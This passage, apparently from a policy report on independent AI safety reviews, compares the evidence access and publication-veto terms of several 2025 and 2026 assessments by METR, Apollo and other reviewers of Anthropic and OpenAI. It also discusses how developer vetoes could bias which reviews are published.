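The 2025 pilot is a good model for handling such gaps. Anthropic marked each place where it had removed text, and METR saw both versions. METR then assessed how much was missing, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the removals fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with Anthropic. The last assessment is especially useful because a short removal can matter more than a long one.

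Reviewers have worked under very different terms. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) needed OpenAI's approval to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe a lighter review of the August report under similar restrictions. These are the terms of four assessments from 2026:

| Assessment | Evidence available | Developer's power over publication |
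|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to questions | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review |
| METR on automated research, November | A private version of the risk report and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
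| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November | Selected models, data, monitoring systems and staff | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

When companies can veto unfavourable reviews, the published ones may look better than the full set, and no statement in a published review can fully solve this problem. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they did not change any conclusions before publication. That is reassuring about their review, but readers would never see a review that a company had blocked. Announcing an assessment in advance, as OpenAI and Apollo have done, helps because people will notice if the two reports never appear.
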